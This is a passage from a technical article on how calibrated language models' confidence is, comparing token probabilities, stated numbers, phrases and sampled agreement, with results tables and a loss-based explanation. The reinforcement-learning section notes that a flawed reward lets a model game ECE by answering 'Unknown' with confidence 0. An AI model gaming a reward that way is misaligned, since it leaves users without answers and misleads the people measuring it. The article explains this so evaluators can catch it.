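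In these 2022 experiments, the largest model was well calibrated when it judged answers taken from multiple-choice tests, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. It was worse at judging its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples helped, mostly by improving calibration rather than by separating right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than their own, perhaps because the mistakes a model makes are ones it rates as plausible.

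Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers. The gain was smaller for code and mathematics. This method requires some extra sampling, but no separate grouping step.

P(True) requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Later training also makes it less well calibrated. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.0 base models were better calibrated on trivia than the versions trained to follow instructions. Fitting a rising curve from P(True) to accuracy on 2,000 graded answers removed almost all of the calibration error. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, calibration was poor and the correction helped only somewhat.

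### A number in the reply

The simplest method is to have the model write its confidence:

```
Answer the question in as few words as you can.
On the next line, give the chance that your answer
is right, as a number from 0 to 1.
Question: Where did Richard Feynman take his first degree?
```

If the model replies "MIT" and "0.9", a program extracts the 0.9 and pairs it with the judgment of whether "MIT" is correct. The event being predicted is again that this answer is correct. But the 0.9 is text that the model wrote, and nothing in ordinary training on text ties it to the model's error rate. Most confidence statements in the training data come from people describing their own knowledge.

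In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of problem. They tested it on other arithmetic, using a score equivalent to ECE with equal-count bins. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below some number, stated confidence scored 0.164, better than the answer's token probability (0.337). On multiplication and division it scored 0.190, worse than token probability (0.094) and worse than always giving the same confidence (0.085). The model seemed to state only confidence values that had appeared in its training examples.

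A year later, chat models could do this without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several methods on five of them. These are the ECEs for GPT-4:

| Source of confidence | Trivia | Science exams | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled replies | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated number, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
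| Phrase, with a value from a survey | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, with a value fitted to accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

(The paper's definition of ECE mentions squared errors, but its Brier scores fit absolute gaps much better.)

Asking for four guesses with a probability for each and keeping the most probable one helped a lot on the two harder sets. Written reasoning before the answer didn't help. The comparison somewhat favours stated confidence because, as shown earlier, the share of the most common answer among only ten samples is too high on average. For the Claude models, the samples also came from a truncated distribution (top-p = 0.7), which inflates the shares further. But doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference, so sampling noise probably isn't the main reason stated confidence did better.

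These models are now outdated, and later results are less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) turned MMLU into open-ended questions and tested LLaMA and Mistral models. Confidence was poorly calibrated both with P(True)-style prompts and when the models stated it as a number, and calibration didn't improve as the models became more accurate.

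One problem is that the stated numbers bunch near the top of the scale. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six recent models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of its replies, although its accuracy was 78%. Small models can be worse. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models stated at least 95% in over 87% of the replies that a program could read. Such confidence is close to constant, so it has the drawbacks of constant confidence described earlier.

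The number also depends on the prompt. For GPT-3.5, Tian and colleagues got an ECE of 0.068 on trivia when the model wrote its answer and confidence together, and 0.131 when they asked for the confidence afterwards in a second prompt. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the request for confidence, which moved the confidence of between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. If the insurance company used that threshold, rewording the request could change how it handles 40 to 91 of every 1,000 questions.

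### When the number is missing

Some replies contain no usable number. The model may write "fairly sure", run out of space or ignore the format. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies state 0.9 and 810 of those are right. The other 100 have no number, and 40 of them are right. The ECE then depends on how the researcher fills the gap:

| Treatment of the 100 replies | ECE |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0 |
| Fill in 0.5 | 0.01 |
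| Fill in 0 | 0.04 |
| Fill in the average, 0.9 | 0.05 |

None of these measures the model's confidence in those answers. Leaving such replies out is reasonable if the system would send them to an employee anyway, but the result then covers only the remaining questions, which may be easier. A paper should report how many replies are missing and how it handled them.

### Phrases instead of numbers

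A prompt can instead offer a list of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A shorter version might be:

```
Question: Where did Richard Feynman take his first degree?
Your earlier answer: MIT
How likely is this answer to be right? Reply with one of:
almost no chance, unlikely, about even, likely, almost certain
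```

To compute ECE, we have to turn each phrase into a number. If the prompt gives a range for each phrase, we can use the middle of the range. Tian and colleagues tried two other methods. One took the values from a survey that asked 123 people what probability each phrase suggested. The other took the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions where it had used the phrase. If the answers it called "likely" were right 55% of the time, "likely" became 0.55.

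The fitted values gave much lower ECEs, but some reduction was inevitable because fitting corrects the miscalibration before we measure it. A low ECE with fitted values shows that the accuracy behind each phrase is stable across question sets. A user who reads "likely" as 75% is still misled, so the survey values are the relevant ones for a product that shows phrases to people.

Models may also assign different probabilities to these phrases than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares models' values with a human benchmark. It also asks a model to turn a number into a phrase and the phrase back into a number. A model that uses the phrases consistently should return a number close to the original.

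### Phrases as distributions

People use "likely" for a range of probabilities and disagree about the range. Assigning each phrase a single number hides this variation. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) represents each phrase as a distribution over the values from 0 to 1. "Maybe", for instance, could have the density 6s(1 − s) at confidence s, which peaks at 0.5.

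Each answer then counts towards every bin instead of just one, with a weight equal to the share of its distribution in that bin. With two bins divided at 0.5, each "maybe" counts as half an answer in both. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE. Because the weights spread smoothly, the result depends much less on the number of bins.

Treating a vague phrase as a distribution tends to raise the ECE, even when the distribution's average is exactly right. Suppose a model says "maybe" for all of its 100 answers and 50 are right. If "maybe" is treated as the single number 0.5, the ECE is 0. If it is treated as a distribution spread over two bins, its average is 0.31 within the lower bin and 0.69 within the upper one, while the accuracy is 0.5 in both, so the ECE is 0.19. Other phrases in the same bins can offset some of this increase. The score therefore partly measures vagueness,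 and it isn't comparable with an ordinary ECE.

In their comparison of language models, Wang, Lam and colleagues reduced each phrase to its mean, which avoids the problem. The models chose from 12 phrases whose distributions came from GPT-4o:

| Model | Science: number | Science: phrase | TruthfulQA: number | TruthfulQA: phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
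| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Phrases did better every time, but changing the prompt also changed the answers. GPT-4o got 30% of the TruthfulQA questions right when it gave its confidence as a number and 35% when it used a phrase, so not all of the difference is due to confidence.

The distributions can also be used to work out how often to replace one phrase with another to improve calibration, for example changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". This lowered GPT-4o's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.22 to 0.10 and left its science score about the same. People can use the same kind of advice, and the paper applies the method to radiologists' reports on chest X-rays.

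### Turning an open question into multiple choice

Option letters give clean probabilities, so another method is to make the options. We sample some answers, group them by meaning, keep one wording from each group and show the model the list:

```
Question: Where did Richard Feynman take his first degree?
(A) Princeton
(B) MIT
(C) Harvard
Answer:
```

The confidence is the rescaled probability of the letter the model chooses, and the option with that letter is graded as right or wrong. This confidence is the probability that the option is the best on the list, even if the list doesn't include the right answer. If the right answer is on the list for only 80% of questions, and the model chooses it for 90% of those, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of only 0.72. Adding "none of the above" may not fix this, because the models in the earlier experiment rarely chose it.

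If the options come from a test instead of from the model, they also give the model a hint. A model that would never have generated "Calcutta" on its own may identify it as the answer when it is listed.

The wording problem returns if the list has two names for the same answer, because they split its probability. Equivalent names must therefore be grouped before the list is given to the model.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini chose "D" too rarely on a hard science test, regardless of which answer was listed there, and that its accuracy fell when the options were shuffled. Averaging each answer's probability over several orders should reduce the effect, but this requires more runs.

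Post-training also affects the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* separates uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format, such as whether to begin with a letter at all. Worked examples resolved the format uncertainty for base models, whose letter probabilities were then well calibrated. Chat models were overconfident with or without examples. In one model, Zephyr, confidence stayed level during instruction training and rose sharply during preference training. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence of chat models from 2022 by dividing all token scores by 2.5.

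A related method, from *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), also has the model generate rival answers and state its confidence in each one separately. If it gives MIT 0.9 and Princeton 0.6, dividing by the total of 1.5 lowers the confidence in MIT to 0.6. A rival that only rewords the answer would wrongly lower that confidence, so the method gives less weight to rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. This again requires a judgment about meaning.

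### Training on graded answers

Since untrained confidence is so unreliable, the obvious step is to train it. Kapoor and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions with a model's answers, graded the answers and trained the model to predict the grade. The prompt is much like the one for P(True):

```
Question: Where did Richard Feynman take his first degree?
Proposed answer: Princeton
Is the proposed answer correct?
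(i) no
(ii) yes
```

The confidence is the probability of "ii" divided by the total probability of both options, and the event is that the grader accepts the answer. Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat the untrained methods. Adding a penalty for moving the model far from its original predictions lowered the average ECE over six models from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC hardly changed (0.702 without the penalty and 0.716 with it).

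What the model learns is less clear. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the grades, the resulting confidence was worse but still useful, so it must have come partly from the question, since some topics are harder. A Mistral model also predicted LLaMA-2's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 did. The confidence therefore doesn't necessarily depend on anything private to the model, which means an open model can estimate the confidence of a closed one.

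Kadavath and colleagues' classifier P(IK), described earlier, estimates the probability of yet another event, that a randomly sampled answer to the question will be correct. It was trained to predict the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. It was very well calibrated on trivia questions like those in its training data but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

Chaudhry and colleagues used corrected P(True) values to train Gemini to add phrases expressing its confidence to its answers. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer. This makes sense, because a model that writes "probably" first must state its confidence before it has produced the answer. But training a model to report a better signal doesn't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach a small Gemma model to state how much its sampled answers agreed. The method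 failed the test chosen in advance and worked only after a later change.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Newer methods use reinforcement learning, where the model produces an answer and a confidence and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Rewarding only correctness encourages guessing, because a wrong guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the confidence:

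reward = v − (c − v)²

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true chance of being right.

The v at the start is essential. Without it, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 does better, with a reward of 0. Doubling the penalty causes a milder version of the problem, because the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5.

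Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the necessary passages. The table gives its accuracy:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
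| Correctness minus squared error | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Minus squared error only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A model trained with a flawed reward could learn to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. If it did this every time, its ECE would be 0, so a paper that reports ECE after such training also needs to report accuracy.

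Damani and colleagues found that the sound reward greatly lowered ECE on questions like those in training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence. Without the analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward.

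On six other question sets, the first model's ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the base model and 0.46 for the model trained for correctness. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still far too large for setting a confidence threshold. Later work refines the training signal. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the squared error directly to the probabilities of the confidence tokens, and *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

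### The wording problem comes back

None of these methods adds up the probabilities of different wordings, but all of them require judging whether an answer is correct, and that judgment depends on how the answer is worded. Tian and colleagues used a language model to compare answers with the key, and switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 for trivia because GPT-3.5 often disagreed with a person. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracks models' answers through a conversation. Some answers seemed to change from right to wrong after one type of message, but in each of the study's 24 test units, at least 80% of these changes came from the name-matching program rather than from real errors.

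Training can build the grader's mistakes into a model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues used exact match to grade questions about texts. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but matches the answer key's exact wording only 72% of the time. The reward trains it to state a confidence of 0.72. Its ECE is then 0 under exact match, but a reader who accepts any correct wording would find it underconfident by 0.08.

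The model can also give the same answer a different confidence when it is worded differently. It might give a P(True) of 0.88 to "MIT" and 0.93 to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", perhaps because the full name looks more like text from a reference work. With a threshold of 0.9, the company would send out only the second. The tests by Xia and colleagues suggest that such differences are usually small, but even a small difference can change the decision when the threshold falls between the two values. Rewriting each answer in a standard form before asking about it gives one number per answer. Averaging over several wordings also works, but again requires a list of wordings.

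### Stated confidence and repeated behaviour

Stated confidence is practical because it works with any model that writes text and needs only one reply. It is also the number that users see. If they act on answers marked "90% sure", evaluators should measure whether 90% of those answers are right, however the model produced the number.

The objection is that a model's stated confidence may have little to do with what the model does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. In *Not One Belief*, one type of follow-up message typically made the model's answer more probable without raising its stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that simple classifiers that read small models' internal activity reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence was near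 chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The internal activity therefore contained some of the relevant information that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

Sampling, however, misses the errors that a model repeats. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* looked at nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model, and for four of them, three further samples all repeated the error. Stated confidence ranked the answers better than agreement between samples did, but the comparison is weak because there were so few errors.

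Repeated sampling can expose overconfidence without an answer key. Suppose a model answers a question with MIT in half of its replies and Princeton in the other half, and states a confidence of 0.95 each time. At most one answer is right, so at most half of the replies are correct, and the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 0.45. Damani and colleagues ran a similar check by adding up the average confidence in each distinct answer to a question. When only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. After they trained their model, the total stayed close to 1 on familiar questions but still exceeded 1 on new kinds of questions.

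## What measurements have found about language models

Most measurements have found that models trained only to predict text are close to calibrated, and that later training often makes them overconfident. In an early and widely cited example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) gives GPT-4's ECE on lettered questions from MMLU as 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. These figures count the probabilities of all four options, so they are more useful for comparing the two versions of GPT-4 than for comparing GPT-4 with other models.

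A base model could be well calibrated over four answer letters but badly calibrated over the meanings of the sentences it writes, because its training doesn't group sentences by meaning.

### Over 650 evaluations of open models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on more than 60 open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, along with Microsoft's phi-4. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and the set included both base models and versions with post-training. The questions came from four sets:

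- GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Each model answered with a word or phrase, with a full sentence, or, on the two mathematics sets, with written reasoning. The confidence was the share of 50 samples that fell in the largest answer class, and the error measure was SmoothECE with a fixed bandwidth. There were over 650 evaluations in total.

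Base models that answered directly were close to calibrated in nearly all cases. It made little difference whether they replied with a phrase or a sentence, although sentences allow far more wordings. Calibration error in these models was not correlated with accuracy. Size also made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions with lettered options, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, had found that larger base models were better calibrated. Both results can be true, since small models may have trouble with the lettered format itself.

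A small base model can therefore be wrong about most of SimpleQA and still be calibrated, provided its samples disagree often enough.

### Instruction training and preference training

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. They differ from base models in several ways at once, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Training | Calibration |
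|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Text prediction only | Fairly good |
| Zephyr SFT | Also trained to imitate example replies to instructions | Fairly good |
| Zephyr DPO | Also trained on preferences between pairs of replies | Clearly worse |

Calibration got worse during preference training, which matches the earlier finding for Zephyr on lettered questions. One family of models can't prove a general rule, but there is good reason to expect preference training to harm calibration more than imitating example replies does. Imitation uses the same penalty as text prediction, which pushes probabilities towards real frequencies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones.

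Training on rewards has a similar problem. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but one of them is right 60% of the time on questions of this kind. If it gives that answer with probability q and earns 1 point for being right, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The average reward is highest at q = 1. A model trained to maximize it would give the same answer in all 50 samples, so its confidence would be 1 and its accuracy 0.6. Minimizing the text-prediction penalty would have led to q = 0.6. Real training usually stops before q reaches 1, partly because developers penalize large departures from the original model.

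### Reasoning and the weak plurality

Written reasoning also worsened calibration, even in base models. On both mathematics sets, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. Post-trained models that did the same were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

Reasoning can lead to underconfidence because accuracy is measured on the most common answer, which can be right far more often than a single reply. Suppose a model solves a word problem 50 times. It gets the right answer, 72, in 30 samples, and makes various slips in the other 20, which lead to wrong answers such as 70, 74 and 96. The right answer is by far the most common, but its confidence is only 0.60. If the same thing happens on 98% of the questions in a test, the average confidence is about 0.60, the accuracy is 0.98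 and the ECE is about 0.38.

A value of 0.60 would be about right for someone who receives one random reply, since that is how often such a reply is correct. It is too low only for a system that takes the most common answer, and that system could correct it by fitting a curve that maps agreement to accuracy on graded questions.

### Why predicting text could calibrate answers

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the results for base models with an argument about training loss. Take all the questions where a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.70, and suppose that answer is right on 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 6/7 and that of every other string by 4/3. The top answer's probability would fall to 0.60, and the wordings within its class would keep their relative probabilities. The average loss would fall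 by

0.6 ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.30) ≈ 0.023

Training works by finding changes that lower the loss. If a change this simple would help, a well-trained model should already have made it.

The same reasoning works at any confidence c and accuracy a. Multiply the probability of every string in the top class by e^t, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The average loss changes by

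ln(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a, so a slightly negative t lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a slightly positive t lowers it if the model is underconfident. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so no value of t lowers the loss when c = a. A model is therefore calibrated over its answer classes exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

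A real model can't adjust whole strings directly, because it produces one token at a time. To make the change, it has to adjust each token according to g, the probability that the reply will end up in the top class if it continues with that token:

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − g + g·e^t)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.75 to MIT being Feynman's university and should lower it to 0.60, which requires e^t = 0.5. If the reply starts with "Massachusetts", g is nearly 1, and the token's probability falls by a fifth after rescaling. If it starts with "Princeton", g is nearly 0, and the token's probability rises by 60%. If it starts with "He", as in "He studied at MIT", g is still 0.75, and the token's probability stays the same. The adjustment then happens when the model reaches the name of the university.

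To do this, the model needs to estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing one. It doesn't need to identify the right answer. This estimate is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but usually not for a long calculation, because the model has to do the calculation to reach an answer. Even after writing out one solution, it would still need to estimate how often other attempts would have led to the same number. The argument therefore doesn't predict calibration for models that reason before answering.

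### What is proved and what is conjectured

The explanation has three steps, and only one has a complete proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over answer classes exactly when no shift of probability to or from the top class, depending only on confidence, would lower its loss | Proved for any grouping function, with a version for approximate calibration |
| Training on text leaves no shift that would lower the loss and is easy for the model to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a similar but weaker claim |
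| Such shifts are easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution over answers | Proved only that a small circuit can compute the shifted probabilities from those predictions |

The last two steps can fail. Training may never find a small circuit even if one exists, and developers may stop training before the model has made every easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the full chain as a conjecture with experimental support.

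The argument also requires test questions that resemble the training text, because the proof applies to the distribution on which the loss is low. The paper gives TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, as an example where the argument is likely to fail. A model that accurately predicts how often people repeat a false belief may give that belief a high probability.

The model in the earlier example was calibrated overall but underconfident on geography and overconfident on medicine. It could lower its loss by raising its confidence on geography and lowering it on medicine, but only if it could tell the two subjects apart. Language models can do this easily, so the argument predicts that they will be calibrated within each subject too. It gives no reason to expect calibration within groups that the model can't recognize, such as questions whose answer key is out of date.

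This may also explain why image classifiers are often worse calibrated than base language models. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on held-out text rises. Developers of image classifiers care mainly about accuracy, and may keep training while the held-out loss rises.

### The adapter test

If the argument is right, models that can easily predict their own answers should be better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K. They tested each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with all three answer styles, which gave 15 combinations.

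For each combination, they trained an adapter to predict the 50 sampled answers to each question from the question alone. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed. For the reasoning style, the adapter was trained to give the final answer immediately, without the reasoning that the original model would have written. They held out 2,000 questions to test the adapters.

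The score was the adapter's loss minus the semantic entropy of the original model's answers, which is the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. If the original model gives one number 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, the entropy is 0.56. An adapter that predicts 50% for each has a loss of 0.69, so its score is 0.13. An adapter that predicts 75% and 25% scores 0. The score doesn't depend on which number is correct, so the test doesn't require an answer key.

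Combinations with a small gap had low calibration error. The large gaps and errors came from the reasoning style and from the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences.

This supports the explanation only weakly, because the 15 points come from one model family and one question set. Most of the bad cases use the reasoning style, which differs from the others in more than predictability. For example, its accuracy is much higher, which leaves more room for underconfidence. The small model's result is stronger evidence, because that model did badly without any reasoning. A better test would vary question difficulty within one answer style and check whether calibration worsens as the answers become harder to predict.

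### Five commercial models

People mostly use post-trained models whose base versions aren't public. Wang and colleagues compared stated and sampled confidence for five of these models on three question sets. This table gives 10 of the 15 combinations. Its last column shows the ECE a model with the same accuracy would have if it were certain of every answer.

| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, sampled (Sem1) | ECE if always certain |
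|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.664 |
| SimpleQA: Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.518 |
| SimpleQA: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.391 |
| SimpleQA: Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.740 |
| PopQA: GPT-5.4 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.601 |
| PopQA: Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.495 |
| PopQA: Mistral Large | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.611 |
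| Humanity's Last Exam: GPT-5.4 | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.899 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.795 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: Mistral Large | 0.053 | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.947 |

None of these models was close to calibrated by either measure. The lowest error in the full comparison was 0.17, for Gemini on SimpleQA with the Sem2 estimator. Post-training is a plausible cause of the miscalibration, given the results for open models, but this comparison can't confirm it without the base versions.

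Sampled confidence usually did better than stated confidence. Sem2 had the lowest error of the three measures in 12 of the 15 combinations. Stated confidence had the lowest error in the other three: Claude on SimpleQA, Claude on PopQA, and Mistral on PopQA.

On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer made up 0.835 of its sampled answers on average, which exceeds its accuracy by 0.353. That gap almost exactly equals its sampled ECE, so practically all of the error is overconfidence. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.203 and averaged at most about 0.685, since ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Claude often repeated a wrong answer while stating less confidence than its consistency implied.

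For this model and this kind of question, the insurance company would get a more accurate average from the stated number. That doesn't show that the stated number is better for identifying wrong answers.

The comparison probably makes stated confidence look somewhat worse than it is. Wang and colleagues treated a missing number as a confidence of 1, which raises the average. They also averaged the stated confidence over all 50 replies, including those that gave a different answer from the graded one. If some replies give "MIT" with a confidence of 0.9 and others give "Princeton" with 0.4, the graded answer, MIT, gets a confidence between 0.4 and 0.9.

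### How accuracy limits the error

If a model is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign, so its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the ECE can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that is always certain reaches this limit. Its ECE is 0.95 on a hard test where it gets 5% of the answers right, and 0.03 on an easy test where it gets 97% right.

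An underconfident model's expected calibration error can be no larger than its accuracy, a limit reached when the model gives every answer a confidence of 0. A very hard test can therefore show severe overconfidence but hardly any underconfidence, and the reverse is true of a very easy test.

In the table above, Gemini's stated error on SimpleQA (0.377) is lower than GPT-5.4's (0.515) mainly because Gemini answers more questions correctly. An always-certain model's error is the limit for an overconfident model with the same accuracy. Gemini's error is 96% of its limit, and GPT-5.4's is 78% of its own. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern among the overconfident open models, whose errors had little relation to accuracy beyond what this limit imposes.

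Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, asked four OpenAI reasoning models to state their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, then computed the root-mean-square error. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Hard test: accuracy | Confidence | Error | Easy test: accuracy | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |
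| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 96.2 | 100 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 96.9 | 99 | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |

(The errors on the hard test are slightly smaller than the differences between average confidence and accuracy, which is impossible if both cover the same answers, so the calculations probably differ in which answers they include.)

o1 was almost always certain on both tests, but its error was about 20 times as large on the hard one. The models were somewhat less confident on the hard test, but for o1 and o3-mini, confidence fell far less than accuracy.

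Han and colleagues showed that o3's lower calibration error was mostly not a real improvement. They replaced each model's confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100. For o3's answers, this gave an error of 36, which was not significantly worse than the 34 from its own confidences. Those confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale, and accuracy hardly varied with them. On a test where most answers are wrong, lower confidence reduces the error even if the model's confidences don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

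The same habit made o3 the worst calibrated of the four models on GSM8K. When Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's calibration error on that benchmark fell from 24 to 9. o3 didn't give the explanation, but it stopped stating confidences below 50.

### Reading the errors on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 questions by academic specialists. The models available at the time got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. These calibration errors, like those on the public leaderboard, are root-mean-square errors of stated confidence, so they are a different measure from the ECEs from Wang and colleagues.

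Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard includes these results:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

Gemini is more overconfident than Nova Pro relative to what its accuracy allows, even though its calibration error is 29 points lower. Gemini's error is 95% of what it would be if the model were always certain, compared with 84% for Nova Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro has both a lower error than Nova Pro and a lower percentage, at 68%.

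In the leaderboard's newest results, from the second half of 2026, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right and has an error of 39, which is 86% of the error it would have if it were always certain. The second most accurate model gets 46.5% right and has an error of only 20. Gemini has almost exactly the same accuracy but an error of 51, so the difference must come from the models' confidences. An error of 20 is also lower than random confidences would give at that accuracy, which is a little under 30. The error alone still doesn't measure how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5, also a recent entry, has an accuracy of 46.1% but no published calibration error.

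The way the test was made also inflates the calibration errors of the earliest models. Its organizers accepted a question for human review only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 draft questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 800 right. If the organizers keep only the 200 it gets wrong, its accuracy on the finished test is 0 and its calibration error is 80 points. The models used for filtering were probably overconfident anyway, but this test overstates how overconfident they would be on questions chosen without regard to their answers. Later models were not used in the selection, so the effect on them should be weaker, though they may still share some of the older models' mistakes.

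Mistakes in the answer key also add to the measured calibration error. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Those subjects make up 18% of the test, so the mistakes could lower a very strong model's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points and raise its apparent overconfidence by the same amount.

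The organizers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, of which Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% correctly. At that accuracy, a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of only about 20 points, the same as the second-placed model's error on the full test.
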